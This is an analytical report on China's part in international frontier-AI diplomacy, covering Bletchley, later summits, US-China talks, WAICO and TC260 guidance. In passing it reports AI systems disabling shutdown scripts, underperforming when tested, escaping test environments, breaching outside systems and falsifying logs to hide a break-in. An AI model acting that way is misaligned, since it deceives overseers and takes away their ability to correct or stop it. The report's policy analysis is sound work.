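# China in international AI safety diplomacy, and the prospects for an intergovernmental body on frontier AI risk

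## What kinds of international arrangement on frontier AI are in question?

China has taken part in international diplomacy on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence since November 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement by 28 countries and the European Union at a summit in Britain. Since then it has published plans for the global governance of AI, founded an AI organisation based in Shanghai and opened official talks with the United States, its chief rival in AI. No intergovernmental body yet has the power to inspect the most capable AI systems or to restrain the companies that build them. Whether an intergovernmental body could emerge depends largely on the kind of body, since a government that would never admit inspectors may be willing to sign a statement or nominate scientists to a panel.

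The diplomacy takes place in four settings. The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The United States and China hold a direct dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations. China has also begun to found its own organisations, chiefly the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026.

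### Frontier AI and the risks that cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and those that developers are about to build. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "advanced AI" in much the same sense, for systems that are highly capable and general purpose. It also notes that any such definition is difficult because models at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next. A body whose remit followed the frontier would have to keep revising it, and older models would drop out of the remit while remaining just as useful to an attacker.

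Their case for acting internationally rests on externalities. People in one country can use an AI product from another and do harm in a third, so even a state that regulates its own developers well remains exposed. This holds for at least three classes of risk.

Misuse means using a model to attack others, most worryingly through computer intrusions or biological weapons. Ho and colleagues already cited systems in 2023 that had reinvented dangerous chemicals and solved basic problems in synthetic biology. By May 2026 the American company Anthropic was withholding its model Mythos from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol, in part to keep such models from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

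Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and may not be able to stop. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives two recent cases. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Australian breach is already a small international incident, because an American company's software entered another government's system.

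Military miscalculation is the danger that armed forces act on an AI system's error, or that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that AI incidents are either accidents during research or deliberate attacks, and that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about anything involving nuclear command and control. Speed matters because a victim may be unable to tell an accident from an attack in the first hours.

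Ho and colleagues argue that a shared scientific view and common standards help to make AI development and use safer, and so help to address misuse and accidents. They think neither addresses the pressures of geopolitical competition. For those, they propose monitoring whether states comply and controlling inputs such as chips, but they warn that agreement gets harder as monitoring gets more intrusive. Official talks between the United States and China have so far leaned towards the easier part of this range. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has suggested that the talks cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, both of which are more a shared danger than a matter of rivalry between the two governments.

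### Six forms of arrangement

People who call for an international AI body often name an existing organisation rather than describe a design. They propose "an IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or "an IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material. Ho and colleagues started instead by listing eight functions that somebody would have to perform. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries to apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs. Ho and colleagues then grouped these functions into four model institutions.

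- A Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to establish a scientific position on what advanced AI can do and how to manage its risks. The IPCC is the obvious precedent.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states to implement them and perhaps check that they do. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the IAEA.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop AI systems and spread access to them, much as Gavi, a public-private partnership, does with vaccines.
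- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and the models they need for safety work, on the pattern of CERN, the European physics laboratory.

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models. They distinguished coordinating national policies from enforcing restrictions. They also included looser arrangements: forums where states reach political agreement and set norms, and mechanisms for stability and emergency response, such as early warning of nuclear accidents under a 1986 IAEA convention.

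Together, the two schemes cover the six forms of arrangement that matter most in diplomacy with China. These forms differ in who belongs, what the arrangement may require, and what happens when a member refuses.

| Form | Who belongs | What it may demand | When a member refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration (Bletchley) | Any invited state that signs | Nothing beyond the words that the signatories accepted | Criticism at most |
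| Dialogue (US-China talks) | Usually two governments | Attendance, and as much candour as each side chooses | The talks stall or lapse |
| Scientific panel (IPCC) | Governments, with experts whom they nominate | Evidence and comments on drafts, but no change of policy | The disputed wording weakens or disappears |
| Standards body (ICAO) | States, sometimes with companies and civil society | Common rules in domestic law, and reports on their use | Loss of certification, and of market access if other members act on it |
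| Inspectorate (IAEA) | States that accept inspection by agreement | Records and access to sites, which for AI would mean data centres | A finding of non-compliance, after which other states decide on penalties |
| Joint laboratory (CERN) | Partners that pay for it | Money, staff, computing power, access to models | The partner leaves and loses its share of the work |

Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization combines a standards body with an inspectorate, but the two would require very different concessions from states. In the mildest form of monitoring the paper describes, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, go further by checking whether a country has adopted the right regulations and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. Only in the most intrusive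 form would inspectors search for large data centres and visit them. A government could accept much of the first two and still object to the last, because a data centre may hold state secrets as well as commercial ones.

Refusal has consequences only if other members are willing to impose them. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others that tries to build in such consequences. An international organisation would certify countries whose AI regulation meets common standards, and members would put up trade barriers against countries that lack a certificate or have uncertified AI in their supply chains. Each state would police its own companies, which would keep foreign inspectors away from trade secrets. Civil aviation already works this way, with states barring flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification. The analogy is weaker for the United States and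 China, because the threat of exclusion puts pressure on a country that needs the others' market more than they need its products, and it is doubtful that either country is in that position.

Opinions differ on how many states to include. Maas and Villalobos report concerns that very broad forums move slowly and settle for the weakest terms that all members will accept. They also report the counterargument that a forum without China may produce a fragmented regime or collapse in a dispute over who was invited. Ho and colleagues would let a small group of states with frontier developers address urgent risks first, though they concede that such a group would find it harder to enlist others later. For frontier AI, even the smallest sensible group would include both the United States and China. One mildly encouraging finding in the survey is that technical experts from the two countries readily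 work together on technical AI standards, though their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

A joint laboratory would put a developer's most valuable asset at risk, because researchers who study a model closely can copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggest that restricting membership and compartmentalizing information would partly address this risk. Some papers in the survey go much further and propose a single multilateral facility for advanced AI, with a worldwide moratorium on larger systems elsewhere. Enforcing the moratorium would require an inspectorate, so the proposal would face an inspectorate's hardest problem as well as the problem of shared control.

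The Frontier AI Collaborative differs somewhat from the other proposals because its main purpose is to spread technology. It could still help reduce risk if states had to accept safety rules to get access. Ho and colleagues treat this as speculative, and they note that the systems most worth sharing are also the most open to misuse.

Founding a new institution is one option among several. States can regulate at home in ways that have effects abroad, as the United States does with its export controls on AI chips. They can also apply existing international law, or give existing organisations responsibility for AI. Maas and Villalobos, who set out these alternatives, caution that governments have come to prefer extending old institutions over creating new ones, and that American policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. China has departed from this trend with WAICO,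 which its founding agreement makes an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

### Which Chinese bodies take part

The foreign ministry speaks for China in most of these settings. It publishes the country's position papers on AI and files them under its arms control department, as the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Issues* shows. Its North America department led the Chinese delegation to the 2024 talks with the United States. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* lists the rest of that delegation in the order of the Chinese readout, beginning with the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.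 Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes these four as supporting agencies.

Within China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and writes binding rules. It produced the country's regulation of recommendation algorithms and then a three-year road map for governing all internet algorithms, which needed help from other regulators, including the industry ministry (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). The science ministry handles research policy and took a softer line on AI, encouraging large technology companies to set up ethics committees and audit their own products. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2022) described this as out of step with the state's increasingly hands-on approach, and called Chinese ministries notoriously competitive. Both accounts predate current AI models, and the balance between the ministries may have shifted.

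China's commerce ministry became involved because the two governments made their new AI dialogue part of the trade consultations that Vice Premier He Lifeng leads for China and Bessent leads for the United States. The ministry announces the dialogue's results, as in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no body in Beijing has clear authority to judge how dangerous a frontier model is, though it counts the security ministries, the armed forces and newer technical networks such as the China AI Safety and Development Association among those with a stake. It finds no single body responsible for the task in Washington either. Governments can issue a declaration or hold a dialogue without such a body, but a standards body or an inspectorate would need someone in each country with the power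 to make companies disclose their records.

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- **October 2023.** China issues its Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes support for discussions in the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI, in a passage that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes.
- **November 2023.** China and the United States sign the Bletchley Declaration.
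- **May 2024.** Chinese and American officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
- **November 2024.** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **July 2025.** Premier Li Qiang presents a thirteen-point action plan on global AI governance in Shanghai and proposes WAICO, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts.
- **August 2025.** The UN General Assembly establishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325.
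- **May 2026.** Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- **July 2026.** Representatives of 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai; Foreign Minister Wang Yi signs for China.
- **September 2026.** The two governments hold a first session of the AI dialogue, on the Chinese commerce ministry's account, and agree to set up a channel for AI incidents.
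- **November 2026.** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, on Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

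## Why did China sign the Bletchley Declaration?

China probably signed because the text required few concessions and because staying away would have left the first summit on frontier AI to other governments. This is an inference from what Chinese officials said and did, since no internal record of the decision is public, and other explanations also fit.

### What the signatories agreed

The core of the declaration is a shared description of risk. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) says that frontier models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", partly because nobody fully understands what they can do. It singles out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories call many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and resolve to "intensify and sustain our cooperation"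 on those most likely to come from frontier AI.

The declaration's programme is modest. The signatories will build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each will develop its own policies in response, including safety-testing tools and more transparency from developers. They also promise to support a research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

A government could keep every promise in the Bletchley Declaration without passing a law, delaying a model or letting a foreign official into a data centre. The declaration sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities and creates no secretariat. It twice allows policies to differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and its signatories pledge to act on frontier risks only "as appropriate". It states that developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility"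 for safety, but only encourages them to be open about how they meet it. The declaration does not address military AI, chips or open-source release (publishing a model so that anyone can run and modify it).

*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) describes a draft dated 16 October that was blunter than the final declaration. The draft warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", while the final text has a vaguer phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The final text kept the word "catastrophic" but changed the models' "most dangerous capabilities" to their "most significant" ones. No public record shows who asked for these changes, so they can't be attributed to China. Any of the governments or companies that saw the draft might have requested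 them.

### Britain's invitation

By July 2023, people were urging Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to invite China to a summit on AI regulation, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023). Britain wanted to lead the world on AI regulation, but Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) argued that it could hardly do so without China, which had strong AI capabilities and had already written detailed AI rules. Chatham House also thought that Britain wanted China in a new international AI research body.

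The invitation was awkward given the rest of British policy towards China. The government's own foreign policy review had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", and ministers had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of the country's 5G networks. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider and work with allies instead. Horsfall's *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* quotes her as writing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit.

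Sunak defended inviting China in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He said that inviting China might not have been easy, but it was right. His technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, later compared the problem to climate change, where countries achieve little by acting alone (NBC DFW, *China says it will back global consensus on AI*, 2023).

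Truss and Sunak were partly addressing different questions. Truss doubted that China would keep its word, while Sunak claimed only that talks without China would be pointless. Her prediction is hard to test because the declaration contains so few commitments that a government could break.

China had accepted the invitation, but Sunak could not say with "100% certainty" that its officials would attend, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

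### Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October, two weeks before the summit, Xi Jinping announced a Chinese text on the same subject. He was speaking in Beijing at the Belt and Road Forum, which centres on China's overseas investment programme. China's ambassador to the United Nations forwarded the text to the Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). China therefore came to Bletchley with its position already on record at the UN, the setting it traditionally prefers.

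In *We will work with global community on AI*, Zheng (2023), China's ambassador in London, counts 11 proposals in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) and groups them under development, security and governance. The Initiative overlaps with the Bletchley Declaration on testing, human control and respect for national differences, but the two differ on access to technology and on where governments should negotiate.

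| Subject | Global AI Governance Initiative | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the danger | "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models |
| Human control | AI must always remain "under human control" | "unintended issues of control" may cause substantial risks |
| Testing | A system "based on AI risk levels" | Safety testing by developers, with better metrics and tools |
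| National differences | "full respect for differences in policies and practices" | Approaches may vary with "national circumstances" |
| Access to AI | "equal rights to develop and use AI", and open-source release | Help for developing countries to build capacity |
| Exclusion and trade | Opposition to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" | Nothing |
| Military use | A "prudent and responsible attitude", above all from major countries | Nothing |
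| Rights | "rights and interests of humanity" | "human rights and fundamental freedoms" |
| Where to cooperate | UN discussions on a new international institution | Existing forums and further AI summits |

The Initiative's wording on human control is, if anything, firmer than the Bletchley Declaration's. It also asks for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. By signing the Declaration, China accepted a separate category for frontier models and a mention of catastrophe, neither of which is in the Initiative, and a reference to human rights, which the Initiative avoids. It did not have to withdraw anything in the Initiative to do so. The German broadcaster DW reported that Xi was still using the Initiative's wording on human control in July 2026.

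### Wu's speech and the disputed second day

Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, spoke for China at the opening session on 1 November. His speech followed the Initiative closely, in places word for word. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him calling for testing by risk level and for AI that "always remains under human control". He also said that countries of any size have equal rights to develop and use AI, and asked for AI to be publicly available on open-source terms, as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023), a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, says the delegation promoted the Initiative and pressed for more representation of developing countries.

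The next day, Sunak chaired a smaller meeting whose guests included US Vice President Kamala Harris and the president of the European Commission. Britain described the guests as "like-minded" and did not list China among them. Wu was absent from the official handshakes and group photograph. His ministry said on 3 November that he had attended the meeting, according to a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2023).

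The longer version of that report, which Kontan reprinted as *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), gives several possible reasons for the silence. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had already said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. China had not backed the day's agreement on testing AI models. Wu was also junior to the others in the room. The Chinese ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British, and a British spokesperson would not discuss individual countries. According to Horsfall, Chinese officials attended both days, but Britain did not invite them to a public meeting on safety and security risks. This account is compatible with both governments' conduct.

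Under the testing agreement, governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union, and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China is not on the list, and its ministry declined to tell Reuters why it had not agreed. Its absence is less striking than the press coverage implied, because 17 other signatories of the declaration are also missing, including India, Brazil and Spain.

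### A seat where rules are made

China acted as a government would if it mainly wanted a say in future rules. It came to a Western summit even though it preferred the UN, and Wu offered to contribute to an international mechanism for governing AI. China also objected to being left out, with Wu's ministry correcting the impression that he had missed the second day. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that every country there had agreed to nominate experts for a report on the science of AI safety. Zheng wrote afterwards that China, as an advanced AI power, thought it time to outline its own vision, and he presented the Initiative as part of China's role in developing global rules.

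The China AI Safety and Development Association, which China set up later, provides better evidence. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced around the time of the Bletchley summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents, finds that the association exists mainly to represent China in international discussions. It shows few signs of testing models itself, as the British and American institutes do. The paper argues that the government supports the association primarily because it wants to take part in global affairs. The association's launch at the Paris summit in February 2025 also shows that China will work on frontier AI outside the UN.

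The study concerns a decision made more than a year after Bletchley, so it supports this explanation only indirectly. Some of China's conduct in 2023 also fits the explanation badly. Two days before the summit, Chatham House thought that Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute. China then sent a vice-minister of science, a modest choice if it aimed to shape rules, though a government that expected a snub might well have chosen someone junior.

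### Concern about the risks

Some prominent Chinese scientists were worried about the risks of AI. In October 2023 a group from China, North America and Europe met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Two of the four conveners were Chinese. They were Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. The group warned in a joint statement that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". CHAI published the statement on 31 October, the day before the summit, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

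The signatories wanted much more than the Bletchley Declaration contains. They asked governments to register models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of developers. They proposed red lines, with the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, including all its copies. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Several of the Chinese academics who signed also attended the summit, according to a Financial Times article quoted in a LessWrong post.

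Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, suspected that official tolerance of such statements might be a signal. He was discussing a different text, a paper of 26 October in which Yao and other Chinese academics called for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, he told Henshall and Gordon (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, and he would not have been surprised if the academics had cleared the paper with officials first. He thought clearance could mean either that officials shared the worry or that they found it useful to take part in safety discussions, if only to gain time for China's own AI development.

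The same reasoning applies to the Ditchley statement, whose signatories included the chairman of the government-supported Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. MIRI notes that Yao and Zeng are now among the leaders of the association that represents China abroad, so signing did them no visible harm. That is reasonable evidence that officials tolerated the message, but much weaker evidence that they agreed with it. Drexel's remark about clearance was a guess.

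Official statements at the time suggest other priorities. The Ditchley signatories wanted registration to cover open-source copies of powerful models, since developers can't control a model once it is published. A day later, Wu asked for AI to be publicly available on open-source terms. He may also have been worried about misuse, but his request suggests that access to technology came first. At a conference in Beijing that summer, he had talked of ChatGPT ushering in a "new industrial revolution", according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*.

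Singer and colleagues trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. They find that the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley, and among the signatories of an earlier public statement about extinction risk, helped make safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. If they are right, the scientists' influence in Beijing was partly a result of the summit, whereas this explanation requires that their worries led Beijing to attend.

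### A platform against export controls and exclusion

On 17 October 2023 the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The next day Xi announced the Initiative, which opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. Chatham House interpreted this language as a reference to the American controls. Wu insisted at Bletchley that all nations have the right to develop AI, which Drexel interpreted as the same complaint.

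Chinese commentary on the summit also followed this line. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) presented China as a voice for the developing world. It quoted Qin An, of the China Society of Police Law, accusing the "like-minded" countries of forming a "small circle" against China. Britain's handling of the second day helped Beijing make this argument by giving it a fresh example of exclusion.

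The timing is weak evidence, because officials would presumably have been drafting an 11-point initiative for a major forum well before 17 October, and Washington had imposed the first version of the controls a year earlier. A bigger problem is that the declaration contains none of China's complaints. A wish for a platform explains why China came and what it said there, but not why it signed, since Wu could have made the same speech without signing.

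Drexel suggested a subtler version to Henshall and Gordon. If China's leaders concluded that export controls had made it impossible to catch up with American AI, they might push for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down. There was little sign of this in 2023. The Initiative calls for wider access to AI and an end to barriers, and it proposes no limit on model capability.

### The low cost of a non-binding text

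China signed the declaration, which was vague and had generous exceptions, but did not join the more demanding agreement on testing models before release. This is what we would expect if China's decision depended on how much each agreement demanded of it.

China made some concessions by signing. It accepted the declaration's language about catastrophe, which Global Times reported without softening, and gave its support to a summit that a close American ally had organised outside the UN. Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* describes the declaration as the first international agreement that China and the US had both signed since a 2018 deal on Arctic fishing. That description is generous, because the declaration is not binding.

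Refusing to sign would also have separated China from the developing countries it claims to speak for, since India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all signed. Sim reports rising expectations of a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden later that month, with AI as an easy subject for agreement, so a public refusal shortly beforehand would have been awkward.

Signing required little of China, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why China attended. Combined with the wish for a seat, it accounts for more of China's conduct than either of the other two explanations. It also makes the signature limited evidence of China's willingness to join a stronger arrangement. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford pointed out to Henshall and Gordon that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear non-proliferation in 1968 while on bad terms. Drexel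 replied that American diplomats find China unwilling to treat shared dangers separately from the wider rivalry. The declaration does little to settle this disagreement, because neither the United States nor China gave anything up to sign it. The testing agreement would have been a better test, but it is unclear whether Britain ever offered China a place in it.

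## What has China said and done about frontier risk since 2023?

Since the Bletchley summit, China has joined most of the broad international statements on AI but not some of the more specific ones. At home, an official standards committee has included loss of control in three successive editions of its guidance, the latest in September 2026. Regulators have so far made little of that guidance binding, and Chinese developers have disclosed less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American companies.

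### Which joint texts China accepts

Governments have negotiated joint texts on AI at the summits that followed Bletchley, in the UN General Assembly, and at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. None of the eight texts below is binding.

| Date | Text | Main subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | General principles for military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
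| March 2024 | General Assembly resolution 78/265, led by the US | Safe and trustworthy AI for development | Joined the consensus | Sponsor |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | AI safety, including severe frontier risks | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| July 2024 | General Assembly resolution 78/311, led by China | Building AI capacity in developing countries | Sponsor | Joined the consensus |
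| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | More detailed guidance on military AI | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Practical steps on military AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Wide access to AI and its benefits | Endorsed | Endorsed |

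Whether the United States signs a text doesn't predict whether China will. China signed in Paris, where the United States and Britain refused, and in New Delhi, where the United States agreed. China has also accepted texts at meetings hosted by Western countries, in The Hague and Paris.

China has tended to accept general texts and stay out of more specific ones. It signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the more specific Seoul Ministerial Statement, whose signatories agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risk. Their examples included a model that helps non-state actors to make chemical weapons or that evades human oversight. Similarly, China endorsed the call to action in The Hague but not the more detailed REAIM blueprint. A text's focus on development is a weaker guide. The two UN resolutions and the Paris and New Delhi texts, all of which China accepted, deal largely with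 spreading the benefits of AI, but the call to action in The Hague offered developing countries little.

China seems most willing to sign texts that require little of it, as at Bletchley, especially when they also promise access to technology. Eight cases are too few to be sure, and the refusal at A Coruña is weak evidence because the United States refused as well. China cannot have objected to everything in the blueprint, because two months later Xi and Biden agreed on one of its provisions, human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

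In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Basu (2026) describes the development texts as part of a wider strategy. He argues that China used to gain influence mainly by exporting infrastructure such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and now also wants to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance to favour state control. The July 2024 resolution came from a group of eighty countries and UN entities that China co-chairs with Zambia. Basu thinks American policy has made this strategy easier. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance treated safety concerns as a hindrance, and in New Delhi the American delegation promoted the "dominance" of American chips and models.

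Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China also has a commercial motive. If Chinese regulatory standards spread, they write, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models and American companies will face higher costs.

Basu also wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed China's approach or backed its new institutions. That claim needs some revision now that 29 countries have signed the WAICO agreement, although a country can join without adopting China's views on censorship. His argument explains the development texts well, but it does less to explain why Chinese regulators spent three years writing guidance on AI escaping human control.

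### The 2025 Action Plan and Xi's Shanghai speech

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about development. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". According to Basu's summary, its thirteen points cover computing power, data centres, networks, data standards and sustainable development as well as safety. The plan includes sovereignty as a principle and also reflects it by naming the UN, where every state has a vote, as the "main channel" for AI governance.

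On safety, the plan proposes information sharing between countries and a system for testing AI risks. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* called these proposals detailed but found it unclear how China would carry them out. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, follows Chinese AI safety more closely than almost anyone else writing in English.

A year later Xi gave the keynote at the same Shanghai conference, his first appearance there. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he asked four questions, including how people should get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. His answers fall under the same three headings as the Action Plan.

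On development, Xi called AI a new engine of economic growth and encouraged open-source release. The only new pledges in his speech were three to developing countries, listed in Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026): 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with blocs such as the African Union and BRICS, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

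On sovereignty, he asked governments to oppose stretching the meaning of "national security" in AI and putting one country's security above another's. This is China's usual complaint about chip controls, phrased diplomatically. He also said that AI should not make national cultures less distinct, and asked for the UN to play an important role.

Xi repeated his 2023 Initiative's wording on human control and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments should improve their measures against loss of control. He set no threshold or deadline and named no type of model. The complaint about national security comes directly after the passage on human control, under the same heading, so a listener in Washington could easily have taken both for an argument about export controls.

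### Official guidance and binding rules

The speech quickly affected technical guidance. In September 2026 TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The preface refers to Xi's four questions, and the principles repeat his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word.

The first of the framework's three editions, published in September 2024, said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with people for control (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). The second, a year later, described a sudden leap in intelligence before such events and added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely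 serious (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

In the third edition the committee treats some of this as current. It says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, with models that learn, optimise and improve themselves, and that people may fail to foresee or control the speed and direction of the technology. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour describes three kinds of incident from industry reports:

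- models that refused an instruction to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script;
- models that noticed a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done;
- models that broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and intruded on real systems outside.

The committee also asks for research into common guidelines on catastrophic risk. It concedes that users can remove the safeguards from open-source models, a Chinese speciality, and that developers can't fix every copy.

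Elsewhere, TC260 describes promoting innovation as the first task of AI governance. Its section on risks inherent in the technology lists countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which has nothing to do with how a model behaves. It also counts producing illegal information as a model failure, and in China illegal information includes much political speech. The number of Chinese documents on AI "safety" therefore overstates official attention to frontier risk.

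None of the three editions has the force of law. The Carnegie Endowment described the second as a useful guide to how China's AI policy community thinks, and a possible preview of technical standards and regulations. The standards that followed were narrower at first. In *AI Safety in China #21*, Concordia AI found in 2025 that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not emerging frontier risks, and that legislators were in no hurry to pass a general AI law. Geopolitechs doubted, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that the lively academic debate about AI governance had much influence on policy.

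Regulators have since moved towards firmer rules in response to AI agents. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of attacks on OpenClaw, a popular agent program. The Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the topic drew more than a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In May the Cyberspace Administration, the state planner and the industry ministry told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Their joint policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and leaves the final decision with the user.

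The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Depending on what it contains, the standard would be the clearest sign yet that China intends to regulate loss of control. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that TC260's earlier report on agents concentrated on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, though it also mentioned limits on autonomy.

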